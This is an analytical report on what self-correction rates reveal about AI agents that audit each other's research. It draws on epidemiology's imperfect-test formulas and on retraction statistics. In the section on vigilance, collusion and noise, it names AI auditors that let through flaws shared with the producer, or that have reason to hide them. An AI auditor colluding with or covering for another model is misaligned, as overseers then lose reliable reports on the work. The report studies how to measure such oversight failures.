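# Self-correction rates as evidence about AI systems that audit their own research

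## What a self-correction rate counts, and who reports one

A self-correction rate is the share of a project's research results that the project weakened after checking them, for example by narrowing, correcting or withdrawing them. The rates discussed here come from research by AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools such as a code interpreter or a proof checker. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as a research agent if it carries out at least one stage of research, anywhere from choosing the idea to writing the manuscript, and selects the next action within that stage itself. Such agents now write many papers, and other agents check many of those papers. Some projects publish how many results they weakened after checking. An overseer, meaning anyone who must decide how far to trust the output, would like to use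 that figure to measure how well the checking works. Whether the figure can be used this way depends first on what the project counted.

### How agents audit each other

In the simplest arrangement, one agent, the producer, makes a result such as a proof, a computation or a paper draft. Another agent, the auditor, looks for faults in it and writes down its objections. The auditor is often the same model started again with an empty memory, so it has not followed the producer's reasoning and has no earlier answer to defend. The producer then repairs the work, weakens the claim or rejects the objection, and a new auditor may check the revision. Larger projects run this exchange among many agents at once, in one case 936.

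Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, describe a project of this kind. They gave ordinary coding agents a field or topic, a collection of papers and some software, and told them to make useful progress and not stop. They supplied no scientific ideas. In their prompt, they told the agents to have every result reviewed by a fresh agent with no shared memory of the work, and to correct any fault found in old or new results. When the agents wrote a paper, five fresh reviewers checked each stage, and the cycle repeated until no major issue remained. Most runs used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and sometimes one company's model checked the other's work. Within a few weeks, on subscriptions costing $800 a month, the agents had filled a repository that the researchers sort into 45 potential papers, 22 of them complete drafts.

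A fresh copy of the model has no reason to defend the earlier reasoning, but it has the same training, so its review is only partly independent. Ding and colleagues point out that self-critique can improve an agent's search for answers without providing an independent check on the answer. Gusev and Bernal Neira concede the same limitation in their own reviewers, which can miss the same errors as the agents they review.

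### Unit, denominator, stage and time

In this report, a downgrade is any recorded weakening of a research claim after a check. An agent may restrict a theorem to fewer cases, correct a number, mark a statement as unsupported, or withdraw the result. Journals do this formally through corrections, which report an error but leave the paper standing, and retractions, which withdraw the paper. The self-correction rate, D, is the number of downgraded results divided by the number of results audited. D has a definite value only after someone specifies what counts as one result, which results belong in the denominator, whether the count covers the time before or after release, and how long the checkers had.

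These choices can matter more than the quality of the work. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), for example, yields several rates from one small audit. People translated 50 published theorems into a formal language that a computer can process, and reviewed the translations by hand. Claude Fable 5 then audited each file twice, and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra audited each once. The models found translation mistakes in 11 files. In 7 others, they found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the printed theorem is false. The team fixed everything before release, and by October 2026 nobody had found another mistranslation. So D is 22% for the translations before release and zero after it, and a reader who saw only the second figure would not know about the 11 mistakes. For the journal papers, 14% needed a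 correction.

The same source gives figures for a larger collection, FormalConjectures, which has 3,604 formal statements and 511 merged fixes for mistranslations. That is about 14 fixes per 100 statements, but not necessarily 14% of statements, because one statement may have needed several fixes.

Someone also has to decide how serious a fault must be to count. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) includes a written policy for an AI that audits proofs. Under this policy, the AI should flag a gap in a step if the rest of the proof depends on that step and a competent reader could not fill the gap by standard methods. It should ignore obvious typos, omitted routine algebra and errors in side remarks. A project that told its auditor to flag those too would report a higher rate on the same proofs.

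### 81 certificates and one faulty checker

The best-documented downgrade in Gusev and Bernal Neira's corpus concerns optimization problems in which some variables must be whole numbers and some formulas are nonlinear. The exact minimum of such a problem can be very hard to find, so it is useful to have a lower bound, a number that the minimum cannot fall below. The agents built a pipeline that computes lower bounds and writes a certificate for each one. A certificate is a file of evidence that a separate program, the checker, can replay step by step. The agents first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 models from MINLPLib, a library of benchmark problems.

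Later an auditing agent found that the checker had accepted steps it should have rejected. The checker did not enforce certain conditions on the variables' domains and on curvature, and some inferences that should have been exact were off by up to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The agents repaired the pipeline, replayed every record and withdrew the original claim, keeping the old records so that others could trace the change. Of the old bounds, 188 passed. The agents then ran a new campaign under uniform rules, which certified 203 models, the number given in the final draft.

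The number of bounds fell from 269 to 188. The loss of 81 is 30% of the bounds claimed, or 28% of all 289 models. Counted by paper, the episode is one downgraded draft among 45 potential papers, about 2%. These rates exclude the 203 figure because it came from new production, not rechecking.

The 30% is the share of bounds whose proofs failed the audit, which doesn't mean that those bounds were wrong. Each entry on the agents' list claimed that the minimum is at least some number and that the attached file proves it. The audit invalidated the proof in 81 cases. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that nobody showed any of the bounds to be false. They could all be true, because a bound still holds despite an error in the tenth decimal place of one step if the real minimum is well above it. But nobody showed the 81 to be true either. The later rise to 203 doesn't settle the question, because the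 15 extra models could all come from the 20 that the agents had never claimed.

An unjustified claim calls for a different reaction than a false one, and the distinction also affects two quantities an overseer needs. The flawed share, p, is the share of results that, before any audit, contain a flaw serious enough to deserve a downgrade. The false-downgrade rate, F, is the share of sound results that the auditor downgrades anyway. If each result is meant to certify its bound, all 81 were flawed and the auditor was right about every one. If a user wanted only true bounds and did not care about proofs, some or all of the 81 may have been sound, and downgrading those would count towards F. The stricter standard seems right for this draft, since its title promises "checkable" lower bounds. But a bare "30% downgraded" would not tell readers whether the results were false or only unjustified, and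 many would assume they were false.

All 81 also come from defects in one program, so they are not 81 separate discoveries, and they are weak evidence about how the auditor would do on other kinds of fault.

### Why "agents found every known error" is weak evidence

Gusev and Bernal Neira report that agents found and corrected every error the two researchers know of in the corpus, including the major ones, before any person had looked at the work. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they have checked themselves.

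Finding every known error does not mean the agents had a high catch rate. The catch rate, S, also known as recall or sensitivity, is the share of flawed results that the auditor downgrades. Estimating it requires finding flaws the auditor missed, and here almost nobody could have found them, because agents had reviewed everything and people had read only a part. Suppose the corpus began with 100 flawed results, the agents caught 70, and people then read a tenth of the corpus. They would come across about three of the remaining 30. In the controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, human reviewers noticed between a quarter and a third of the errors planted in a manuscript, so these readers would probably notice one or none. If they noticed none, they could truthfully report that agents had found every known error, even though 30 flawed results remained.

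The researchers did no independent human review of the same material, and they acknowledge that finding no error does not show that none remains. A list of caught errors does not give the share of results that pass the audit and are still flawed, which is the number an overseer most wants.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a case in which a clean review record was misleading. GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture about two bases in representation theory, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex reviewed it. A separate AI proof checker, OSVerify, then found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, ChatGPT and Codex reviewed the new version three more times and raised no objections. OSVerify then found a second error, which invalidated the proof.

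### Three withdrawals and one sign error

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), citing the company's announcement, attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and, as a result, a construction used in the other two. D is therefore 0.4% if it counts withdrawn manuscripts, but a third of that if it counts independent errors.

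OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to an October 9 report by the Chinese financial news site 金融界, *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). The changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and dependencies, and an update to one outdated citation. Corrected statements may well be downgrades, unlike the updated citation, so the rate is between 0.4% and 2.4%, depending on how many of the 14 manuscripts count. A company spokesperson described the process as iterative and said OpenAI tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it cannot fix.

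The denominator is less certain than the numerator. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Dividing by 4,000 would put the rate below 0.1%, but most of those problems led to no posted manuscript, so there was nothing to withdraw. Even 722 is probably too many, because D is a share of audited results and 722 research papers are too many to read closely in a day. OpenAI, as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), said the manuscripts were at different stages of verification and warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." A low rate on the first day mostly reflects how little time anyone had to check the results.

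These counts cover only the first few days. OpenAI keeps a public change log in the repository, and any later entries would raise them. By November there was also another kind of evidence. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OSVerify examined eleven OpenAI preprints, each claiming progress on a central problem, and found a nontrivial mistake in every one. OpenAI's internal review had missed the mistakes, and experts confirmed them. The main conclusions survived revision. The account does not identify the eleven as part of the October 722, so they cannot be added to the 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts, and eleven papers on prominent problems are not a random sample. The share of these papers that needed correcting is 100% if any nontrivial mistake counts, but zero if only the loss of the main conclusion counts.

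Outsiders can calculate figures like these only if a project keeps a record of its failures. A project that silently overwrote its faulty results would have a recorded self-correction rate of zero. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents preserved the old certificates, and OpenAI explained each withdrawal. Many projects release much less. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% released code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

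### Vigilance, collusion and noise

Even when a project has kept full records and stated its unit, stage and period, its self-correction rate can be read in three ways: as vigilance, collusion or noise. Vigilance means that the auditor finds real flaws and the agents act on them. The certificate episode supports this reading for that one case, since the auditor named specific defects in the checker and anyone can replay the records. Collusion means that the auditor lets through flaws that it shares with the producer or has reason to hide. It does not require intent, because two copies of one model may miss the same flaw simply because they had the same training. Such flaws are called shared errors. An auditor that lets them through can still downgrade many results for flaws it does not share. Noise means that the verdicts have little to do with flaws. An auditor instructed to find fault may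 object to a fairly steady share of whatever it receives, sound or unsound, and its project will then report a steady self-correction rate.

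## Why one rate fits three opposite stories

Suppose a project reports that it downgraded 12% of its results. Its auditor could have found nearly every flaw, missed most of them, or given verdicts no better than chance. Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease. The test comes back positive for some healthy people and negative for some sick ones, much as an auditor downgrades some sound results and passes some flawed ones. Their mathematics applies to audits almost unchanged.

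### Where downgrades come from

Take 1,000 results, of which 200 are flawed, so that p is 20%. If the auditor catches 70% of flawed results, it downgrades 140 of the 200. If it also downgrades 5% of the 800 sound results, that adds 40. The project reports 180 downgrades, and D is 18%. In symbols:

D = pS + (1 − p)F

The first term, the flawed share times the catch rate, counts the deserved downgrades, and the second, the sound share times the false-downgrade rate, counts the undeserved ones. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) gives the same equation for diagnostic tests, with the prevalence of the disease in place of p, the test's sensitivity in place of S, and one minus its specificity in place of F. Specificity is the share of healthy subjects that the test correctly clears.

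In the example, 820 results pass the audit. They include the 60 flawed ones that the auditor missed, so 7.3% of what the project releases is still flawed. The general formula is:

remaining error = p(1 − S) / (1 − D)

The numerator is the share of all results that are flawed and pass the audit, and the denominator is the share of all results that pass. The equivalent in medicine is the chance that someone who tests negative is ill.

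### Three projects that each downgrade 12%

The table applies both formulas to three invented projects. The last column gives the share of downgrades that the results deserved.

| Reading | Flawed share (p) | Catch rate (S) | False-downgrade rate (F) | D | Remaining error | Deserved downgrades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | 10% | 90% | 3.3% | 12% | 1.1% | 75% |
| Shared errors or collusion | 40% | 30% | 0% | 12% | 32% | 100% |
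| Noise | 30% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 30% | 30% |

Each project's auditor passes 880 of every 1,000 results. About 10 of those are flawed with the vigilant auditor, 280 with the auditor that shares the producer's errors, and 264 with the noisy auditor. The noisy auditor rejects the same fraction of good and bad work, so the share of flawed results is 30% both before and after its audit.

Rechecking a sample of the downgraded results would only partly help an overseer tell the three projects apart. It would soon expose the noisy auditor, since 70% of its downgrades were undeserved. But it would make the project with shared errors look better than the vigilant one, because all of its published corrections were right, while a quarter of the vigilant auditor's were mistakes. The recheck would miss the shared errors because they are all in results the audit passed.

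Lewis and Torgerson point out that the equation has three unknowns and the data supply only one number. A downgrade rate of 12% is therefore possible whatever share of the results is flawed. If no results are flawed, an auditor that wrongly downgrades 12% of them produces this rate, and the remaining error is zero. If all the results are flawed, an auditor that catches 12% of them produces the same rate, and the remaining error is 100%. So the downgrade rate D alone puts no limit on the remaining error, which is the quantity an overseer most wants to know.

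D does rule out some auditors. It is a weighted average of S and F, so it must lie between them. This constraint is weak but easy to check. For example, a project with a D of 12% cannot have an auditor that catches 90% of flaws and downgrades 20% of sound results, because both rates are above 12%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives the same kind of limit for a disease. If 30% of people test positive and the test wrongly flags fewer than 30% of healthy people, it must detect at least 30% of the sick.

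A dispute early in the COVID-19 pandemic centered on this equation. In April 2020 researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies, and 50 (1.5%) tested positive. After adjusting for the makeup of their sample, they estimated that between 2.5% and 4.2% of the county had been infected. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, redid the calculation to include uncertainty about the test's accuracy. In earlier trials the test had wrongly flagged 2 of 401 samples known to be negative. If its real false-positive rate was a little higher than in those trials, nearly all 50 positives could have been false. Gelman and Carpenter's interval for the infected share of the sample ran from 0% to 1.8%.

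Gelman and Carpenter then let the test's accuracy vary between studies, with weak assumptions about how much. The upper end of the interval rose to 16%, because the test might also have been missing most infections. They considered that interval unreasonably wide, and with firmer assumptions about the test they narrowed it to between 0.1% and 2.1%, using the same 50 positives.

One solution is to add auditors until there are as many independent counts as unknowns. Two auditors checking the same results give three counts (both object, only the first does, only the second does), but there are five unknowns, p and two error rates for each auditor. Three auditors give seven counts and seven unknowns, so the equations can be solved if the auditors make their mistakes independently. Lewis and Torgerson warn that tests with a similar biological basis may not be independent, and every allowance for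 correlation adds another unknown. Three copies of one language model would be a poor choice for this method because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

### The correction, and where it breaks

Someone who knows S and F from elsewhere, for instance by giving the auditor results whose status is already known, can solve the equation for p. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, called the frequency of positive tests "a bad estimate" of prevalence and supplied the adjustment. First rewrite the equation as D = F + p(S − F). Then:

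p = (D − F) / (S − F)

Subtracting F removes the downgrades that would occur even if all the research were sound. Dividing by S − F scales up what is left to allow for missed flaws. This gives a p of (12 − 3.3) / (90 − 3.3), or 10%, for the vigilant project and 12 / 30, or 40%, for the project with shared errors. Once p is known, the remaining error can be calculated.

Researchers who use language models to grade other models have adopted the same correction. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee and colleagues (2025) show that raw scores are biased whenever the judge is imperfect, and warn that some apparent advances may be artifacts of the evaluation. With a good judge, the adjustment can be small. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, an AI judge decided whether two reviewers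 had made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. Raw rates of about 20% moved by less than one percentage point. Raw rates of 5% to 8% moved more because false positives make up a larger share of them. With an F of 3.2%, false positives account for more than half of a raw rate of 5%, and the corrected rate is about 2%.

The estimate of p becomes less certain as the denominator, S − F, shrinks. If D is uncertain by 2 percentage points, the resulting uncertainty in p is 2.5 points when S − F is 80 points and 20 points when S − F is 10 points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that the variance of the corrected estimate grows as 1/(S − F)², so halving the gap quadruples the variance. When S equals F, the formula divides by zero. Edwards and colleagues explain that the observed rate then equals S whatever the true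 prevalence is. The noisy auditor in the table would downgrade 12% of a body of work whether it was perfect or worthless, so the formula can't distinguish the two cases.

The gap between S and F also depends on whose work the auditor is checking. When Fiedler had the model Mistral Large grade answers to biology questions, the gap was 38 points for answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 9 points for answers by Gemma 3, and the interval around the 9 included zero. Fiedler also found a case in biology where using one set of error rates for both Qwen and Gemma led to a confident conclusion that the better model was the worse one. So an overseer who measured an auditor on last year's producer can't assume the measurements hold for this year's, even if the auditor hasn't changed.

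Few projects will have good estimates of F, and the correction depends heavily on F when D is low. Edwards and colleagues work through a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. The false-positive rate had been estimated from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) has a more extreme case. It tested whether titles recommended by AI systems were in a catalog. For one film catalog, it estimated the judge's specificity from just three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

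The share of flawed results can't be negative, so a negative estimate is a useful warning. If S is above F, the formula turns negative only when F exceeds D, which would mean that the auditor downgrades more sound results than the total number of downgrades allows. Either the value of F is wrong for this body of work, or chance has pushed D unusually low.

The correction doesn't help when an auditor never objects. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand and has an automated quality gate. The gate flagged none of 100 conversations, but people then confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. With D at zero, the formula gives a flawed share of at most zero, however poor the gate is. For a gate that flags 10% of conversations and catches about a fifth of the problems, Zhang and colleagues calculate a true rate between 29% and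 56%, depending on S and F, which is far above the 10% a reader would see. They offer that range only as an illustration, because they assumed F and measured S on recurring patterns of failure, not on single conversations.

### Why the rate moves when the research does not

Overseers often look at a trend instead of a single figure, hoping that the unknowns stay constant. This is unlikely in AI projects, because new models replace old ones every few months, often as both producer and auditor at the same time. The next table shows four possible changes, all with F at zero.

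| What changes | Flawed share (p) | Catch rate (S) | D | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor improves | 20% | 30% → 99% | 6% → 20% | 15% → 0.2% |
| Production improves | 20% → 5% | 90% | 18% → 4.5% | 2.4% → 0.5% |
| The auditor gets worse | 20% | 90% → 22.5% | 18% → 4.5% | 2.4% → 16% |
| Both improve | 20% → 10% | 30% → 60% | 6% → 6% | 15% → 4.3% |

In the first row, the self-correction rate more than triples, although the producer makes exactly as many mistakes as before and the released work is about sixty times cleaner. A newspaper might report that the project's research had become three times as unreliable. The rate falls from 18% to 4.5% in two rows, in one because the producer made fewer mistakes and in the other because the auditor caught a smaller share of them. In the last row, a new model halves the flawed share and doubles the catch rate, so the reported rate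 stays the same.

Auditors differ by margins like these. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, inserted 100 errors into 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to each of eleven AI systems. The weakest system caught 30 errors and the strongest caught 71. A journal that switched from the weakest to the strongest could see its corrections more than double with no change in what authors submit. The strongest system also made 512 comments, against 125 from the weakest, and Litvak did not measure how many were false alarms. If an upgrade raises F as well as S, the rate rises further, and part of the rise comes from sound results that the new auditor wrongly downgraded.

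Medicine has many examples of recorded rates that depended on how hard people looked. Patients with severe brain injuries are prone to blood clots in the veins. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a systematic review, found clots in 5.5% of patients where hospitals investigated only when they had clinical reason to suspect one, 15.1% in a group scanned by ultrasound on the seventh day, and 20.7% in a group scanned twice a week. These were different patients in different places, so some of the difference may be real, but the reviewers attribute much of it to how intensively hospitals searched.

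It is harder to show that a trend over time comes from detection. One way is to find a second measure that detection effort doesn't affect. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* reports such a measure for South Korea, deaths from the disease. Recorded cases rose from 46.6 per 100,000 people in 2006 to 115.0 in 2012, then fell to 63.5 in 2015, but deaths did not follow either movement. This suggests that doctors had changed how hard they looked while the number of dangerous cancers had stayed about the same. Research has no death rate, and the nearest substitute is probably the number of errors that outsiders find after release. That works only if outsiders look about equally hard each year.

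Comparisons between projects can mislead in the same way. *Beyond the operating room*, a review of infections after colorectal surgery, cites a study in which hospitals with better audits had higher recorded infection rates. Ranking AI labs by lowest self-correction rate could likewise put the lab with the weakest auditor at the top.

### Three events in 722

In practice, D is estimated from a finite count, and downgrades are often rare. Retraction Watch reported three early withdrawals among OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, a rate of 0.42%. The long-run rate could easily have been different if the same model had written many more manuscripts of the same kind and OpenAI had checked them in the same way for the same length of time. A 95% confidence interval for that long-run rate runs from about 0.1% to 1.2%, with the top more than eight times the bottom.

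The method used to calculate the interval matters at such low counts. The textbook interval, which assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve, would run from just below zero to 0.9%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small samples, because these stay between 0 and 100%. Three events among 722 manuscripts are few enough to cause the same problem as a small sample. Smaller projects have wide intervals even when downgrades are common. If an auditor downgrades 6 of 50 results, D is 12%, and the interval runs from 6% to 24%. The auditor could not tell from a batch of that size whether the project's true rate had halved or doubled.

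A project with no downgrades has an interval too. By a common rule of thumb, zero events in n trials are compatible with a true rate of up to 3/n, so a project with no downgrades in 100 results could have a true downgrade rate of up to about 3%. This is an upper limit on how often the project downgrades results, not on how often they are flawed. The coffee brand's gate flagged none of 100 conversations, and Zhang and colleagues calculate an upper limit of 3.7% for its flag rate, but people had already confirmed 23 defects in those conversations. More conversations would narrow the interval but still leave S and F unknown.

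All these intervals also assume that the events are independent, but OpenAI's three withdrawals were not, since one sign error caused them all. If, as a rough illustration, the manuscripts came in groups of three that either all held up or all failed, there would be about 241 groups and one failure, and the interval would run from about 0.07% to 2.3%. The problem is worse for the optimization bounds that failed after an agent found a faulty checker. Treating them as 81 independent failures among 269 claims gives a seemingly precise rate of 25% to 36%. But all 81 trace back to one defective program, and a different defect could have invalidated none of the agents' bounds or nearly all of them.

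## What retraction and correction statistics can and cannot show

Journals have downgraded published findings for decades through retractions and corrections, but researchers still disagree about what the totals mean. Journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, twice as many as in 2020, according to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, an account by an editor-in-chief. Scientists may be publishing more bad papers, or journals may be retracting a larger share of them. As in the formula for the self-correction rate, a retraction rate is roughly the share of papers that are flawed times the catch rate, provided that journals seldom retract sound work. The catch rate here depends on both someone noticing the flaw and an editor acting on it.

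### Fanelli's four tests

Fanelli (2013), in *Why Growing Retractions Are (Mostly) a Good Sign*, argued in detail that journals had become better at removing bad papers. Scientists and journalists often cited the rise in retractions as evidence of rising fraud. Fanelli compared this "growing misconduct" hypothesis with a "stronger system" hypothesis by looking for places where the two predict different numbers. Most of the data came from Web of Science, a database of journal articles that held about 304,000 corrections, including 2,294 retractions.

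One test compares retractions with errata, which are ordinary corrections. From 1980 on, retractions grew by about 20% a year as a share of all records, while errata hardly changed. Surveys place misconduct at the extreme end of a range of sloppy practices, so Fanelli reasoned that if research practices were getting worse, errata would have grown at least as fast as retractions. This assumes that fraud and carelessness rise together and that errata increase with carelessness. Fanelli did not examine the content of the errata, so the test cannot show whether the errors they corrected became more or less serious over time.

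Fanelli found that between 1992 and 2012 the share of journals that retracted anything grew by a little over 20% a year, while the share that issued corrections grew by less than 1%. Among journals that retracted, the number of retractions per journal also grew by less than 1% a year, an increase small enough to be chance. Fanelli concluded that more editors had become willing to retract, because growing misconduct should have given each editor more cases to retract. This reasoning holds only if misconduct did not spread to journals that previously had none. Fanelli could not rule out such a spread but thought it the less simple explanation.

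These two journal counts are weaker evidence than they look, because retractions were so rare. Suppose 10,000 journals each retract one paper a century on average. In any given year, about 100 of them retract something, almost always a single paper. If misconduct rose tenfold at every journal while editors stayed as vigilant as before, about 950 journals would retract something each year, but the average among them would rise only from 1.005 papers to 1.05. The share of journals retracting papers would rise sharply while the number per retracting journal barely changed, which is the pattern Fanelli found, but in this example misconduct caused the whole increase.

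The last test uses data from the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees misconduct cases in research funded by the federal health department. Between 1994 and 2011, the number of queries and allegations it received nearly doubled, but neither the number of investigations nor the share that ended in a finding of misconduct rose significantly. Fanelli took this to mean that people had become more willing to report misconduct but that misconduct had not become more common. That assumes the office could have investigated more cases if more had deserved it, and Fanelli concedes that its capacity may have been limited. The share of investigations that end in a finding is also a poor measure of how common misconduct is, because it would stay the same if true and false allegations both doubled.

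Fanelli's errata comparison is therefore the strongest of the four, but it depends on what errata measure. Even Fanelli acknowledged that subtler forms of falsification might be increasing as scientists learned to stop just short of what counts as misconduct.

### How long a retraction takes

The time from publication to retraction can also help show whether retractions rose because more papers were flawed or because journals became more vigilant. Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013), in *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, studied 2,047 retracted articles in PubMed, a biomedical database. They argued that if journals now detect flaws faster, this delay should be shorter for more recent papers. It averaged 50 months for articles published in 2002 or earlier and 24 months for later ones.

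Much of that drop may appear only because slower retractions had not happened yet. The researchers searched the database in May 2012, so an article from 2010 could appear in it only if its journal had retracted it within about two and a half years. Steen and colleagues point this out and tried to correct for it. They estimated that, of the articles journals eventually retract, 35% are retracted within one year of publication, 68% within three and 83% within five. They had found 151 retracted articles from 2010, so they divided by 0.68 and predicted an eventual total of 221. Their model suggested that the rise in retractions might be leveling off. Such a forecast can fail badly when journals change how hard they look or authors change what they submit, as the 10,000 retractions of 2023 show.

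Some of the evidence from Steen and colleagues doesn't depend on the delay between publication and retraction. The oldest article in their database retracted for plagiarism came out in 1979, and the oldest retracted for duplicate publication came out in 1990. They conclude that journals now retract for reasons they did not cite in the past. The share of retracted papers by authors with only one retraction also rose, from 46% in the two decades up to 1992 to 63% in the two decades after. They take this as a sign that flawed work had become easier to publish, but the share would also rise if editors had become more willing to retract isolated bad papers. Overall, they conclude that both authors and institutions had changed.

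### Growth per paper, and the work nobody marks

Raw counts also rise because scientists publish more. In *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) corrected for this by dividing retractions by publications. Their data covered 107 million works from 1992 to 2021, about 31,000 of them retracted, and they counted each retraction under the year the paper came out. The retracted share doubled every 5.6 years and reached 0.12% for papers from 2021. Venturini and colleagues treat the share as a proxy for failures of research integrity and compare its growth to that of an epidemic.

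Venturini and colleagues support this reading by counting authors instead of papers. The share of active authors with a retraction doubled every 5.7 years, and they find it hard to attribute the same trend among both papers and authors to editors alone. But the two counts cover largely the same retractions, so both would rise if editors became stricter. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot definitively separate changes in misconduct from changes in detection.

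The data from Venturini and colleagues contain one good sign that detection changed. For retracted papers from 1992, the median delay was about 21 years, so half of those retractions came around 2013 or later. If retractions had come at a steady rate over the 33 years after publication, the median would have been near 16 years, and under the usual pattern, in which most retractions come early, it would have been much lower. The flaws had been there since 1992, so people must have started looking harder at old papers. The median of about two years for recent papers is less informative. They also read it as faster detection, but a paper from 2021 had existed for only about four years when they collected the data.

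Brembs (2026), in *Retraction data are still useless*, argues that it is extremely hard to tell whether a high retraction rate comes from closer scrutiny or from worse work. He also thinks this dispute concerns only a tiny part of the problem. Journals have retracted perhaps 0.02% to 0.04% of all articles, while he estimates that 40% to over 80% of the rest are unreliable, and none of those are marked. The two figures use different standards, since a finding that fails to replicate may be unreliable without deserving retraction. But by his estimates, even if only one unreliable paper in a hundred deserved retraction, there would be at least ten times as many such papers as retractions.

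Brembs thinks scrutiny can be ruled out as the explanation in some cases. Prestigious journals retract more than others, which their defenders attribute to having more readers checking their papers. Brembs cites evidence that these journals publish weaker work. Fanelli pointed out that prestigious journals are more likely to have clear misconduct policies, which would explain the same pattern even if the papers were no different. Steen and colleagues found that journal prestige explained only about 1% of the variation in how long retractions for misconduct took, so extra readers did not speed up retraction much. Brembs also cites the finding that papers by women spend 7% to 15% longer under review, and infers that reviewers hold these papers to a higher standard and that fewer of them later need retracting. But review time is indirect evidence, and longer reviews do not necessarily find more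 errors.

One remedy is to estimate flaws and scrutiny separately. In *How many scientific papers should be retracted?*, Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues (2007) modeled them as separate influences on the retraction count and compared retracting a paper to recalling a defective product. A recall depends on both how many defective cars leave the factory and how many crashes someone investigates. But such a model can separate the effects of flaws and scrutiny only if it includes information about one of them from a source other than the retraction count.

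### Paper mills and the four tests

Fanelli's data end in 2012, before most of the trade in fake papers came to light. Paper mills are businesses that mass-produce fabricated or low-quality papers and sell authorship of them. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of suspected mill papers doubled every 1.5 years, while retractions doubled every 3.3 years and publications as a whole every 15 years.

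Richardson and colleagues also ran a new version of the errata test, comparing closely related areas of RNA biology between 2002 and 2022. In every area, journals issued corrections for about 1.5% to 2.5% of papers a year, but retraction rates ranged from around 0.1% for work on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 to peaks of about 4% for work on microRNAs and cancer. Fanelli had also found steady errata and widely varying retractions, but Richardson and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion. Fanelli used errata to measure carelessness, and concluded from the steady rate that scientists were no sloppier than before. Richardson and colleagues instead use errata to measure how often people go back over published papers. Because that rate is similar in each area, they attribute the extra retractions to extra fraud.

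Paper mills undermine Fanelli's version of the argument. A business that sells invented results has little reason to publish corrections to them, so its output can grow without changing the errata rate. The newer version has a different weakness, because authors who notice a mistake in their own table are usually not the volunteers who hunt for duplicated images, and those volunteers may have concentrated on areas where they had already found paper mills.

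The journal counts are no better as evidence, because paper mills operate by spreading to new journals. Fanelli had thought it simpler to suppose that editors had become stricter than that misconduct had spread in this way. Richardson and colleagues tracked one business, the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), which advertises journals in which it can guarantee publication. Its list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024, and when a major index dropped some of them, ARDA replaced them with others. The number of retractions per retracting journal is no longer reassuring either, since journals now issue retraction notices mainly in batches of more than ten. By Fanelli's criterion that would point to growing misconduct, but it could equally mean that publishers now follow through on the investigations they start.

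The ORI's records provide little evidence about paper mills, because the office covers only research funded by one US government department. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) analyzes 46,087 retractions, in which the United States accounts for under 6% of author affiliations.

Fanelli may have been right about the period up to 2012, but the tests can't support the same conclusion about the 2020s. The share of flawed papers probably did rise. The doubling of suspected paper-mill papers doesn't establish this by itself, because it is also a count of detections, and Richardson and colleagues concede that large-scale fraud may always have existed unnoticed. ARDA's expansion is harder to explain by better detection, because it appears in the business's own advertising rather than in a list of caught papers.

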